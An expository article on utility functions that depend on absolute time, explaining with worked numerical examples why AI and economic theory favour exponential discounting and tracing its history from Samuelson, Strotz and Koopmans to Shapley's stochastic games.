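# Utility functions that depend on absolute time, and why AI theory usually assumes exponential discounting

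## How a utility function can depend on time

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent with that function chooses the action whose expected number is highest. When the agent acts repeatedly, an outcome is a whole course of events, and the function's designer has to decide how the weight of a reward depends on when it arrives. The usual choice is exponential discounting, also called geometric discounting. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

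Under exponential discounting, a reward's weight depends only on how long the agent must wait for it. A utility function can instead depend on the calendar date. For example, if a contractor has a deadline of 1 June, the client pays for work that is ready in May but not in July, however far off June is when the contractor makes the plan.

If an agent weights rewards by how long it must wait for them, and the weights follow any curve other than an exponential one, then in some situations it will abandon a plan without having learnt anything new. An agent that weights rewards by calendar date never does this, whatever the shape of the weights.

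### Trajectories, policies and dates

Time runs in steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent observes something about its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. The whole sequence of states or observations, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and the part so far is the agent's history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history. Because the surroundings may respond randomly, a policy determines a probability for each trajectory. A utility function U over trajectories then gives every policy an expected utility, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest expected utility. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) treats the standard goal of a learning agent, a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, as an instance of this principle of maximum expected utility.

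A function of the whole trajectory can express more than a sum of rewards can. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) point out that a weighted sum cannot express a preference between a fairly flat profile of well-being and one with large ups and downs. A utility function that subtracts a penalty for the steepest drop could. Most AI theory nevertheless uses a weighted sum of rewards, called the return. Its weights can depend on three quantities: the decision date k, when the agent evaluates its options; the event date t, when a reward arrives; and the delay between them, t − k. For example, if date 0 is a Monday and a payment is due on Friday, date 4, the delay is four days on Monday and two on Wednesday, while the event date remains 4.

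The discount weight dᵏₜ is the weight that the agent deciding at date k gives to a reward at date t. The return from date k is then

Gₖ = dᵏₖrₖ + dᵏₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + dᵏₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at date t. In this notation each decision date has its own list of weights, and the lists need not have anything to do with one another. If dᵏₜ depends only on t − k, the agent uses delay weights, which Lattimore and Hutter call "sliding" because the same list moves along with the agent. If dᵏₜ depends only on t, apart from a common scale, the agent uses calendar weights. A weight may also depend on both dates in some less regular way. Children plan a few months ahead and adults think of retirement, and Lattimore and Hutter give this as a reason to let the list change with the agent's age.

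### Markov decision processes and partial observation

The standard setting for such agents is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four components:

- a finite set S of states of the world;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s;
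- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s.

The process has the Markov property: once the current state and action are known, earlier states carry no further information about the next state or the reward. The agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in. Its discounted return from date k is

Gₖ = rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + γ²rₖ₊₂ + …

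so that dᵏₜ = γᵗ⁻ᵏ. The value of a policy in state s is the expectation of Gₖ given that the state at date k is s. The agent conditions on the current state and on nothing else. The date does not appear in the value either, provided the policy ignores it: T, R and γ are the same at every step, so the prospects from state s are the same whenever the agent arrives there.

Textbook definitions differ over where the treatment of time belongs. Kaelbling and colleagues leave the discount factor γ out of the process and introduce it afterwards, as part of what the agent maximises. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) includes γ in the definition as a fifth component, alongside the states, actions, transitions and rewards, and states that it "represents the value of time". In *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, Puterman and Chan (2022) list decision epochs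 first, the points in time at which the agent acts. Putting a single γ inside the definition of the problem makes constant discounting look like a fact about the task and leaves no obvious place for a weight of another shape.

One reason to keep γ below 1 is that it keeps the infinite sum of discounted rewards finite. If no reward exceeds B in size, the sum cannot exceed B/(1 − γ), whereas without discounting it may have no finite value. If the task ends at a known date, the sum is finite anyway and γ can be 1. Murphy adds that discounting encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

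Many agents cannot see the state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that knows an office building's floor plan but sees only the corridor around it, and many corridors look alike. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds two components to the four above: a set of possible observations, and a function that gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. The return is the same sum, including γ, but the agent has to base its expectation on its history or on a summary of that history called the belief state. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the history as all past observations and actions. The belief state gives a probability for each state the world might be in.

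An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how the belief state works. Four cells lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction, and a move into the wall at either end leaves it in place. The agent starts with equal belief in cells 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for those cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. These probabilities contain everything in the agent's history that helps predict the future.

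A belief state does not record the date. An agent with its full history can work out the date by counting the entries, but histories of different lengths can lead to the same belief state. Losing the date does not matter under exponential discounting with an unchanging reward function. An agent whose weights or rewards vary with the date must track it alongside the belief state.

### When the date alone changes a ranking

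To make this dependence precise, take a future x, a sequence of states, actions and rewards numbered from its own first step. The agent could enter the same future at date 0 or at date k. Write Uₖ(x) for the utility that x adds to the trajectory when it begins at date k, and suppose for now that earlier events only add a constant to the total. The utility is time-homogeneous if the agent ranks futures, and gambles over futures, in the same order at every starting date. By the standard theory of expected utility, two functions rank all gambles alike exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So the utility is time-homogeneous if and only if, for every date k, there are numbers aₖ > 0 and bₖ such that

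Uₖ(x) = aₖU₀(x) + bₖ for every future x.

If this fails for some date, the utility is time-inhomogeneous, which means the agent would make some otherwise identical choices differently because they begin on different dates.

The definition allows a utility to mention the date. Suppose U is the sum of γᵗrₜ over all dates t, with the exponent counted from date 0. Lattimore and Hutter write geometric discounting in this way, with no reference to the decision date. A reward at date 50 then has a tiny weight, and it keeps that tiny weight when date 50 arrives, so the agent might seem to lose interest in everything as it ages. But all the rewards still ahead of it have shrunk together. A future with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that begins at date k contributes

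γᵏr₀ + γᵏ⁺¹r₁ + γᵏ⁺²r₂ + … = γᵏ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

which is γᵏ times what it would contribute at date 0. So aₖ = γᵏ and bₖ = 0, and the utility is homogeneous. Dividing by γᵏ turns the weight γᵗ into γᵗ⁻ᵏ, the familiar weight counted from the present, and leaves every ranking as it was.

Date dependence can enter through weights that are not geometric. Suppose a reward at date t has a fixed weight dₜ. A future that begins at date k then contributes dₖr₀ + dₖ₊₁r₁ + …, and homogeneity requires this to equal aₖ(d₀r₀ + d₁r₁ + …) + bₖ for all rewards. The constant bₖ must be zero, since a future without rewards contributes nothing at any date, so dₖ₊ᵢ = aₖdᵢ for every i. Setting k = 1 makes each weight a₁ times its predecessor, so the weights are geometric with γ = a₁. Under any other fixed weights, such as 1/(t + 1)² or equal weights up to a deadline and zero after it, some ranking depends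 on the date.

Time can also enter through a reward function that changes. A seaside kiosk earns more from an ice cream in July than in January, even if its owner discounts at a constant rate. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, write such rewards as rₜ(s, a, s′), with the date as a subscript. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more general model, in which the reward at date t is any bounded function of the date and of all observations and actions up to then. The agent maximises the undiscounted sum of these rewards up to a fixed last date.

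Changing weights and changing rewards are largely interchangeable, because

dₜr = γᵗ × (dₜ/γᵗ)r.

An agent with non-exponential weights dₜ and a reward function that doesn't change over time behaves exactly like one that discounts exponentially by γᵗ and receives rewards multiplied by dₜ/γᵗ. If dₜ falls more slowly than γᵗ, the rescaled rewards grow without limit, which breaks the usual assumption in the theory of discounted MDPs that rewards are bounded.

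Two cases are easy to confuse with an inhomogeneous utility. In the first, the surroundings change but the utility does not. If snow closes a mountain road every winter, the best route depends on the date even for an agent with a constant reward function and a constant γ. In the second, the reward depends on what happened earlier. Lattimore and Hutter describe a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. Pizza is worth 1.0 after a Chinese meal and 0.7 after another pizza, while a Chinese meal is worth 0.8 after pizza and 0.5 after another Chinese meal. The diner's ranking of tonight's options depends on yesterday's dinner, not on the date. Including yesterday's dinner in the state restores an ordinary reward function, and the definition above applies again. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) covers the general case, in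 which the reward is a function of the entire sequence of states and actions.

One can also include the date in the state, replacing the state s with the pair (t, s). Chen and Allen credit Pardo and colleagues with this method for tasks of limited length, where it improved the performance of existing learning algorithms. Formally, the reward function no longer changes over time, since it always gives the same number for the same pair. But no state can now occur on two different dates, so there are no identical futures to compare, and homogeneity no longer constrains the utility function. Whether a utility function is homogeneous therefore has to be judged relative to a description of the state that leaves out the date.

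### An example with two rewards

Suppose an agent at date 0 chooses between a reward of 1 at date 3 and a reward of 1.2 at date 4. If it discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, the earlier reward is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the later one 1.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.787, so the agent waits. A second agent has a deadline, with a weight of 1 on every date up to and including 3 and 0 on every later date. It values the earlier reward at 1 and the later one at 0, so it takes the earlier one.

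Now postpone everything by two dates. The agent decides at date 2, between 1 at date 5 and 1.2 at date 6.

| Weights | Decision at date 0: 1 at date 3, or 1.2 at date 4 | Decision at date 2: 1 at date 5, or 1.2 at date 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵗ, counted from date 0 | 0.729 or 0.787: waits | 0.590 or 0.638: waits |
| 0.9ᵗ⁻ᵏ, counted from the decision | 0.729 or 0.787: waits | 0.729 or 0.787: waits |
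| 1 up to date 3, then 0 | 1 or 0: takes the earlier reward | 0 or 0: indifferent |

The first two rows describe the same agent. Dividing the postponed figures in the first row by 0.9² = 0.81 gives the figures in the second, and the later reward is always worth 1.08 times the earlier one. The agent with the deadline goes from preferring one reward to being indifferent between them, which is enough to make its utility inhomogeneous. Its choice can also reverse. If it is offered 1 at date 2 or 1.2 at date 3, it takes the larger reward, because both fall before the cut-off. If both rewards are postponed by one date, it takes the smaller one.

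The second agent never changes its mind within one problem, even though its choices differ between two problems set on different dates. For example, it makes the same choice between the reward of 1 at date 3 and the reward of 1.2 at date 4 whether it is asked at date 0, 1, 2 or 3.

### Why one fixed utility cannot conflict with itself

An agent is time-consistent if its rankings at different decision dates agree, so that it keeps its plan unless it learns something new. Lattimore and Hutter's strict version requires the agent's weights at any two decision dates to yield the same set of optimal policies in every possible environment. A policy gives an action for every history, so responding to news is part of following the plan.

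Chen and Allen use "time consistency" for a different property, that the same rule for choosing actions by state remains optimal at every later step. An agent with a deadline lacks this property because it will act differently in the same state when the deadline is closer, although it still carries out what it planned.

Any agent with one fixed utility over whole trajectories is time-consistent, meaning that it keeps its plan. To prove this, let U be the utility, with a finite expectation under every policy, and let π be a policy that maximises the expectation of U at date 0. Let h be a history that the agent reaches with probability p > 0 under π. Let V(π, h) be the expected utility of the whole trajectory, past included, given that the agent has reached h and follows π from there.

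Suppose that some other policy σ were better at that point, so that V(σ, h) > V(π, h). Build a third policy, π′, which follows π everywhere except that it switches to σ once h has occurred. Up to h the actions under π and π′ are identical. The probability of a history is a product with one factor for each step, and each factor depends only on what came before it and on the action taken. So the agent reaches h with the same probability p under both policies, and every trajectory that misses h keeps its probability as well. The two policies can differ in expected utility only through the trajectories that pass through h, and therefore

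E[U under π′] − E[U under π] = p × (V(σ, h) − V(π, h)) > 0.

But π′ does better than π at date 0, which contradicts the assumption that π is the best policy at that date. So no such σ can exist, and π is still optimal at h.

The argument does not assume discounting, a sum of rewards, or any regularity over time, so it covers the diner, the kiosk and the agent that dislikes roller-coasters. It does require the agent to judge by the same U throughout and to update its probabilities by ordinary conditioning on what it has observed. The condition p > 0 is needed because a policy could, without lowering its expected utility, prescribe something foolish for a history that never occurs. An agent that also wants good instructions for those histories can choose the best continuation for each one separately.

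An agent that maximises discounted return can ignore past rewards when comparing policies. With weights γᵗ, the utility U of a trajectory is the sum of the discounted rewards received before date k and γᵏGₖ, where Gₖ is the return from date k onwards. At date k the first term is fixed and γᵏ is positive, so the policy that maximises Gₖ also maximises U. The same argument holds for any weights dₜ that depend on the calendar date, with the sum of dₜrₜ from date k onwards replacing γᵏGₖ.

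An agent's preferences can stay consistent over time even in Chen and Allen's model, where each step has its own discount factor, which may depend on the date and on the transition the agent has just made. Some factors may exceed 1, and the paper cites Japan's negative interest rates, in force for eight years from February 2016, as a precedent. The weight of a reward at date t is the product of all the factors between now and then. By date k, the agent's past transitions have fixed the first k factors, and their product scales the weights of all later rewards equally. As long as that product is positive, the agent has the same preferences at date k as it had at date 0.

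A conflict arises only if the agent uses different utility functions at different decision dates. Suppose the agent's fixed deadline is replaced by a moving window, so that at each decision date it gives weight 1 to the present and the next three dates, and 0 to everything later. At date 0 the window covers dates 0 to 3, which gives the same weights as the deadline, and the agent plans to take the reward of 1 at date 3. At date 1 the window covers dates 1 to 4, so both rewards have full weight and the agent prefers the 1.2 at date 4. The agent would carry out the plan it made at either date if it kept using that date's utility function. It has learnt nothing between the two dates, and drops its first plan because its utility function has changed.

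Economists trace time inconsistency to the ratio between the weights on two future dates. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) centers on the rate at which a person would trade consumption at one future date for consumption at another. Under exponential discounting, that rate stays constant as both dates draw nearer. Under any other delay weights, it generally changes as time passes, and each plan is optimal only from the date on which the person made it. For the moving window, the weight of date 4 relative to date 3 is 0 at date 0 and 1 at date 1.

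*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) claims that almost all types of discounting other than the standard one fail to give time-consistent preferences, which is true of delay weights but not of calendar weights. Among delay weights, only the exponential form keeps preferences consistent in every situation, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. But the deadline's calendar weights of 1 and then 0 are far from exponential, and the agent that uses them never has cause to revise a plan.

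## 1937 to 1982: how economists arrived at exponential discounting

The standard economic model of choice over time comes from Paul Samuelson's short paper *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937). He wanted to measure how much utility a person gets from each level of income. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson introduced discounting only as a step towards that measurement.

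A person's purchases show which baskets of goods she ranks above which others. They do not show whether a rise in income from 100 to 110 adds more utility than a rise from 110 to 120, because infinitely many utility functions fit the same purchases. Samuelson's solution was to imagine her spreading her spending over time. She receives a sum of money at date 0 and spends all of it by date b. Prices and her tastes stay constant, and whatever she has not yet spent earns interest at a rate r. Samuelson assumed that she chooses her rate of spending x(t) so as to maximise

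J = ∫ U(x(t)) exp(−δt) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = b,

where U is the utility of spending at one moment and δ is the rate at which she discounts future utility. One unit of time multiplies the weight by exp(−δ), so this is exponential discounting with γ = exp(−δ).

Under the best plan she cannot gain by moving a little money from one date to another. This means that the marginal utility U′, the utility of one more unit of spending, must satisfy

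U′(x(t)) = C exp((δ − r)t)

for some constant C. Suppose δ is 5 per cent a year and r is 2 per cent. Her marginal utility then grows by 3 per cent a year and is 35 per cent higher after ten years. If she spends 100 a week at the start and 80 a week ten years later, an extra pound is worth 35 per cent more to her at 80 than at 100. An observer who repeats this calculation for every date can reconstruct U, apart from its unit and its zero point. Samuelson also suggested a way to find δ by experiment: vary the interest rate until the person spends at a constant rate, at which point r equals δ.

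Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". At the end of the paper he warned that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of this kind. Under that assumption, a person's satisfaction at each moment depends only on her consumption at that moment, and she maximises the discounted sum of these satisfactions. He did not offer the formula as advice either. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* quotes his remark that the idea of drawing ethical judgements of policy from such an investigation "deserves the impatience of modern economists". Frank Ramsey, who used a similar model in 1928, called discounting future utility "ethically indefensible".

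Samuelson's equations describe a person who settles her whole spending plan at date 0. He also noted, as a minor point, that she would still spend exactly as planned if she reconsidered at every moment and discounted from that moment each time.

### Strotz's question

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which discount weights have this property. He considered a consumer who chooses the plan that seems best to her today but can reconsider it later, and asked whether she will carry it out if everything happens as she expected.

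To answer, Strotz had to separate two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. The weight he gives to drinking champagne next 26 September might depend on how far off that day is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. If the distance matters, the weight will change as the day approaches, and will probably rise, but if only the birthday matters, it will stay the same. Strotz wrote that economists had commonly overlooked this difference because it has no consequences in a theory that holds the present date fixed.

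A small version of his consumption problem shows how a person can come to change her own plan. She has 100 units of food for three days, and her satisfaction on each day is the logarithm of what she eats. The best plan then divides the food in proportion to the weights she gives the days. Suppose she gives weight 1 to today, 1/2 to tomorrow and 1/3 to the day after. When she reconsiders the next day, day 1, she gives that day weight 1 and the last day weight 1/2. The table compares her with a person whose weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which are powers of 1/2.

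| Weights by delay | When she decides | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 | Day 0 | 54.5 | 27.3 | 18.2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 | Day 1 | already eaten | 30.3 | 15.2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4 | Day 0 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4 | Day 1 | already eaten | 28.6 | 14.3 |

The first person eats three more units on day 1 than she planned and leaves less for day 2. Strotz called someone who keeps doing this without noticing a "spendthrift". The person with exponential weights keeps to her plan.

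### Why the weights must be powers of one number

Strotz worked in continuous time, but the argument is easier to follow in steps. Suppose an agent's weights depend only on delay, and write D(n) for its weight at a delay of n steps, so that dᵏₜ = D(t − k). All the weights are positive and D(0) = 1. Offer the agent a choice between a reward of size a at date t and a reward of size 1 at date t + 1. At decision date k it prefers the later reward exactly when

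D(t + 1 − k) / D(t − k) > a.

The left side is the ratio of two successive weights, at delays n + 1 and n, where n = t − k. By the time the agent reaches date t, the delay has shrunk to zero and the ratio has become D(1)/D(0). If this differed from the ratio at delay n, one could choose a between the two values, and the agent would prefer one reward at date k and the other at date t. It would have changed its mind without learning anything. A time-consistent agent must therefore have

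D(n + 1) / D(n) = D(1) / D(0) for every n.

Call this common ratio γ. Then D(1) = γ, D(2) = γ × D(1) = γ², and in general D(n) = γⁿ.

Exponential weights are also sufficient for consistency, because moving the decision date forward by one step multiplies every remaining weight by 1/γ, which leaves every ranking unchanged. In Strotz's example, a person decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. If he discounts at a constant rate, the relative importance of the two years is the same in 1957 as in 1956, so he confirms the division. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and showed that it extends to more complicated problems, including ones in which satisfaction depends on past or future consumption, provided that the satisfaction function does not change with the decision date.

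Strotz's result restricts only the part of the weight that depends on delay. In his model, satisfaction at date t may also depend on the date, as it does for the birthday champagne. Suppose the full weight is dᵏₜ = D(t − k)cₜ, where cₜ is any positive number attached to date t. The ratio of the weights on dates t + 1 and t is then

(D(n + 1) / D(n)) × (cₜ₊₁ / cₜ).

The factor cₜ₊₁/cₜ is the same at every decision date, so it cancels when we compare the ratios at dates k and t. Consistency again requires D(n) = γⁿ but does not restrict cₜ. The full weight becomes γᵗ⁻ᵏcₜ, which is the calendar weight γᵗcₜ multiplied by γ⁻ᵏ, a scale factor that depends only on the decision date. The calendar weights can have any shape because cₜ is unrestricted.

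The argument does not determine how large γ is. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that an agent that never discounts (γ = 1) keeps its plans. An agent with γ = 1.05 also keeps its plans, though it cares more about later rewards than earlier ones. Strotz's consumer plans up to a fixed final date, so her total is finite for any γ. Concluding that γ is below 1 requires a further assumption, such as that the agent is impatient, meaning it prefers to have good things sooner, or that it faces an infinite future and its total must converge.

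The uniqueness result does not explain why anyone should have exponential weights, so Strotz offered a separate rationale. He argued that a person who foresees that he will abandon his plans, and cannot bind himself in advance, must plan as if his weights were exponential, because he will keep only plans of that kind. Strotz supposed that most people are born with weights that overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if their weights were exponential. His evidence was anecdotal. People resolve to start saving next month or to stop smoking after the weekend. The US Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, and car dealers advertised that buyers would owe nothing for two months. These anecdotes fit his supposition but don't establish the shape of anyone's weights. Strotz did not think a person who overvalued the near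 future was plainly irrational, as long as he took into account that his later preferences would conflict with his present plans.

### A reversal with hyperbolic weights

A hyperbola is one curve that overvalues the near future in this way. Let the delay n be in days and let

D(n) = 1 / (1 + 0.2n).

The weight for tomorrow is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, times the weight for today. The weight for day 31 is 7/7.2, or about 0.97, times the weight for day 30. An agent with these weights is reluctant to wait from today until tomorrow, but hardly minds the wait from day 30 to day 31.

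Suppose it can have 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31. The table gives the value of each reward as day 30 approaches.

| Decision date | 100 on day 30 | 110 on day 31 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 110 |
| Day 20 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 110 |
| Day 25 | 50.0 | 50.0 | indifferent |
| Day 29 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 100 |
| Day 30 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100 |

For 25 days the agent intends to wait for the larger reward, but after that it wants the smaller one. An exponential discounter whose utility equals the amount of money would make the same choice on all of these dates, because it would always compare γ with 100/110, about 0.91.

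A trader could profit from the agent's change of mind. Suppose the agent holds a claim to 100 on day 30. On day 0 it would pay a small fee to exchange it for a claim to 110 on day 31, and on day 30 it would pay another fee to reverse the exchange. It ends up with its original 100, less two fees. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, this threat of exploitation helped turn exponential discounting from a convenient assumption into a standard of rationality.

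Many people answer questions about money in a way that fits the hyperbola. *A General Theory of Time Preferences* (Ok and Masatlioglu, 2003) describes experiments that offer a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in a year and $110 in a year and a day. Most people seem to take the $100 in the first choice and the $110 in the second. No exponential discounter would answer like this, whatever its utility function for money. If u(100) is greater than γu(110), then multiplying both sides by γ³⁶⁵ shows that it also prefers $100 in a year to $110 a day later.

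These answers rule out exponential weights for the people who gave them, but other theories explain them as well as hyperbolic discounting does. Ok and Masatlioglu cite Ariel Rubinstein's 2002 proposal that people ignore the difference between dates that seem similar. A year and a year plus a day seem similar, while today and tomorrow do not, so a person who reasons this way takes the $110 only in the distant choice. People also answer both questions on a single day and do not decide again a year later, so the answers alone do not show that anyone changes their mind.

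### Koopmans's axioms for an endless future

Samuelson and Strotz both assumed that people add up weighted satisfactions. The economist Tjalling Koopmans instead looked for conditions on preferences from which such a sum would follow. His *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) considers preferences over consumption programmes, each of which specifies what a person consumes in every period of an infinite future. Only the ranking of whole programmes matters in this approach, and the numbers that represent the ranking have no meaning of their own (HET Website, *The Koopmans Axiomatization*).

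Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate the conditions in a simple form. Let x and y be programmes, and let αx be the programme that begins with consumption α and then continues with x, one period later than before. Apart from technical conditions such as continuity, the main assumptions are:

- Sensitivity: at least sometimes, changing consumption in the first period changes how good the programme is.
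- Independence of the first two periods: if a person prefers α today and β tomorrow to γ′ today and δ′ tomorrow when x follows, she has the same preference when y follows.
- Stationarity: she prefers αx to αy exactly when she prefers x to y.

Suppose a person would rather have tea today and coffee tomorrow than coffee today and tea tomorrow. Independence means that her preference does not depend on what she will drink next week. Stationarity means that if two programmes begin with the same drink on the first day, removing that day and moving everything else a day earlier does not change which programme she prefers.

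These conditions lead to exponential discounting in two steps. First, stationarity extends the independence of periods 1 and 2 to later periods, because putting the same consumption in front of two programmes never changes their ranking. Together with the technical conditions, this means one can represent the ranking by a sum, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …, where each period may have a different function.

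The second step uses stationarity again. Placing the same first period in front of every programme moves x₁ into period 2, x₂ into period 3, and so on. Since the ranking stays the same, the sum v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + … must order programmes exactly as v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … does. Two sums of this kind give the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. Each function is therefore the same multiple γ of the one before it, again apart from constants, which do not affect rankings. Writing u for v₁, one obtains

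u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

In the previous section, fixed weights had to be geometric for the agent to rank futures the same way at every starting date. Koopmans's stationarity is the same requirement, applied to programmes without chance, but he did not assume the weighted sum.

The infinite future also explains why γ must be below 1 here, although Strotz's argument left its value open. If γ were 1 or more, an improvement that lasts for ever would outweigh any finite loss today, however late the improvement began. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this with a condition they call tail robustness, under which events far enough in the future have little effect on preferences. Koopmans also derived impatience from simple postulates about utility over an infinite future, at least for certain broad classes of programmes.

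Bleichrodt and colleagues point out a gap in Koopmans's original analysis. He never stated exactly which programmes the preferences covered, and applying his axioms to every conceivable programme forces utility to be bounded. Without that bound, the discounted total can be infinite. For example, if γ is 1/2 and a programme gives utilities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each period contributes 1 after discounting. Bleichrodt and colleagues repair the theorem by considering only programmes with a finite total. They identify these programmes through conditions on preferences alone, because using the discounted sum to define its own domain would be circular. In the repaired version, the discount factor is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

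### Fishburn and Rubinstein's dated outcomes

Experiments usually ask people to choose between a sum of money on one date and a different sum on another, rather than to rank infinite programmes. In *Time Preference* (1982), Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein gave axioms for such choices. An option is a pair (x, t), meaning the person receives x at date t and nothing else.

Two of their axioms, as Fievet states them, concern time directly. Impatience means that a person prefers to receive any positive amount sooner, and does not care about the date if the amount is zero. Stationarity means that if she is indifferent between x at one date and y at a later date, she remains indifferent when both dates shift by the same length of time. For example, someone who is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 in a year must also be indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 in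 six. Together with more familiar axioms that guarantee a well-behaved utility function, these two let us write the value of x at date t as γᵗu(x), where γ is below 1 because of impatience.

But choices between single dated amounts do not determine γ. Suppose a person values a positive amount x at date t at 0.9ᵗx. Squaring this gives 0.81ᵗx², and squaring positive numbers never changes their order. So a discount factor of 0.9 with utility x predicts the same choices as a discount factor of 0.81 with utility x². Other powers produce other discount factors, and Fievet concludes that the discount rate on its own cannot express how strongly a person prefers the present. In Koopmans's setting, choices do determine γ, because a person consumes in several periods and adds the discounted utilities, and squaring each term can change which sum is larger.

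### One decision date or several

Koopmans's axioms and those of Fishburn and Rubinstein describe preferences at a single decision date, while Strotz compared the same person's preferences at different dates. An agent can satisfy stationarity at each date and still abandon its plans if its discount factor changes. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.95 at date 0 and γ = 0.8 at date 1, and must choose between 100 at date 1 and 110 at date 2. At date 0 the rewards are worth 95.0 and 99.3, so it plans to wait for the larger one. At date 1 they are worth 100 and 88, so it takes the smaller one.

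The agent with a fixed deadline in the previous section has the opposite combination. It violates stationarity, yet it never revises a plan.

For an agent whose delay weights stay the same from one decision date to the next, stationarity and consistency coincide. When day 30 arrives, such an agent will compare days 30 and 31 exactly as it now compares today and tomorrow. If it ranks the two pairs differently today, it will therefore change its mind later. Strotz assumed unchanging weights by defining them as a fixed function of delay. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, observes that economists gradually came to treat stationarity and consistency as one idea because both led to exponential discounting, and later work had to separate them again.

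Without that assumption, stationarity needs its own justification. Fishburn and Rubinstein, as quoted by Drouhin, wrote that "we know of no persuasive argument for stationarity as a psychologically viable assumption". Bleichrodt and colleagues find Koopmans's axioms exceptionally appealing, but they regard stationarity as the most critical empirical condition in his model, one that researchers have used both to justify the model and to refute it.

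Some also doubt that rationality requires stationarity. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives the example of someone who prefers fish, vegetables, fish on three successive days to vegetables, fish, vegetables. If a fish day is added to the start of both menus, the first begins with fish twice in a row, and a person who likes variety may switch to the second. Switching violates stationarity, but it is hard to see why it would be a mistake. Even so, a 2016 behavioural economics textbook presents Fishburn and Rubinstein's conditions, including stationarity, as the "axioms of rationality for time discounting".

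## 1953 to 1998: how exponential discounting became standard in Markov decision processes

Researchers in game theory and operations research adopted a constant discount factor for a different reason than economists did. They studied processes with no fixed end and needed the rewards to have a finite sum.

Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the first general dynamic model of a game, according to Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015). Two players move through a finite set of positions. In each round, both choose an action at the same time, and their choices determine what one player pays the other and how likely each position is to come next.

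Shapley did not discount these payments. Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012), in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, explain that he simply added them up, and kept the total finite by giving the game some chance of ending after every round. If that chance is never below s and no payment exceeds M, the expected total cannot exceed

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

If each payment is at most 100 and the game has at least a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each round, the expected total payment is at most 2,000. Shapley also observed that the game could instead go on for ever, with a payment at date t multiplied by γᵗ. A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one player. According to *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (2024), the mathematician Richard Bellman was studying such processes at about the same time.

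### The discount factor as a chance of continuing

Shapley's two versions are equivalent when the chance of stopping is the same in every round. Suppose a process continues after each step with probability γ, whatever the agent does. It then reaches date t with probability γᵗ. An agent that counts all rewards equally, but receives none after the process ends, expects a total of

E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

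where each expectation assumes that the process is still running. This is the discounted return. If the process is still running at date k, it reaches date t with probability γᵗ⁻ᵏ, so the agent can use the same formula again, counted from date k. At γ = 0.9 it can expect ten more steps, including the current one, on every date that it reaches. The end never comes any closer, so the agent has no reason to behave differently as time passes.

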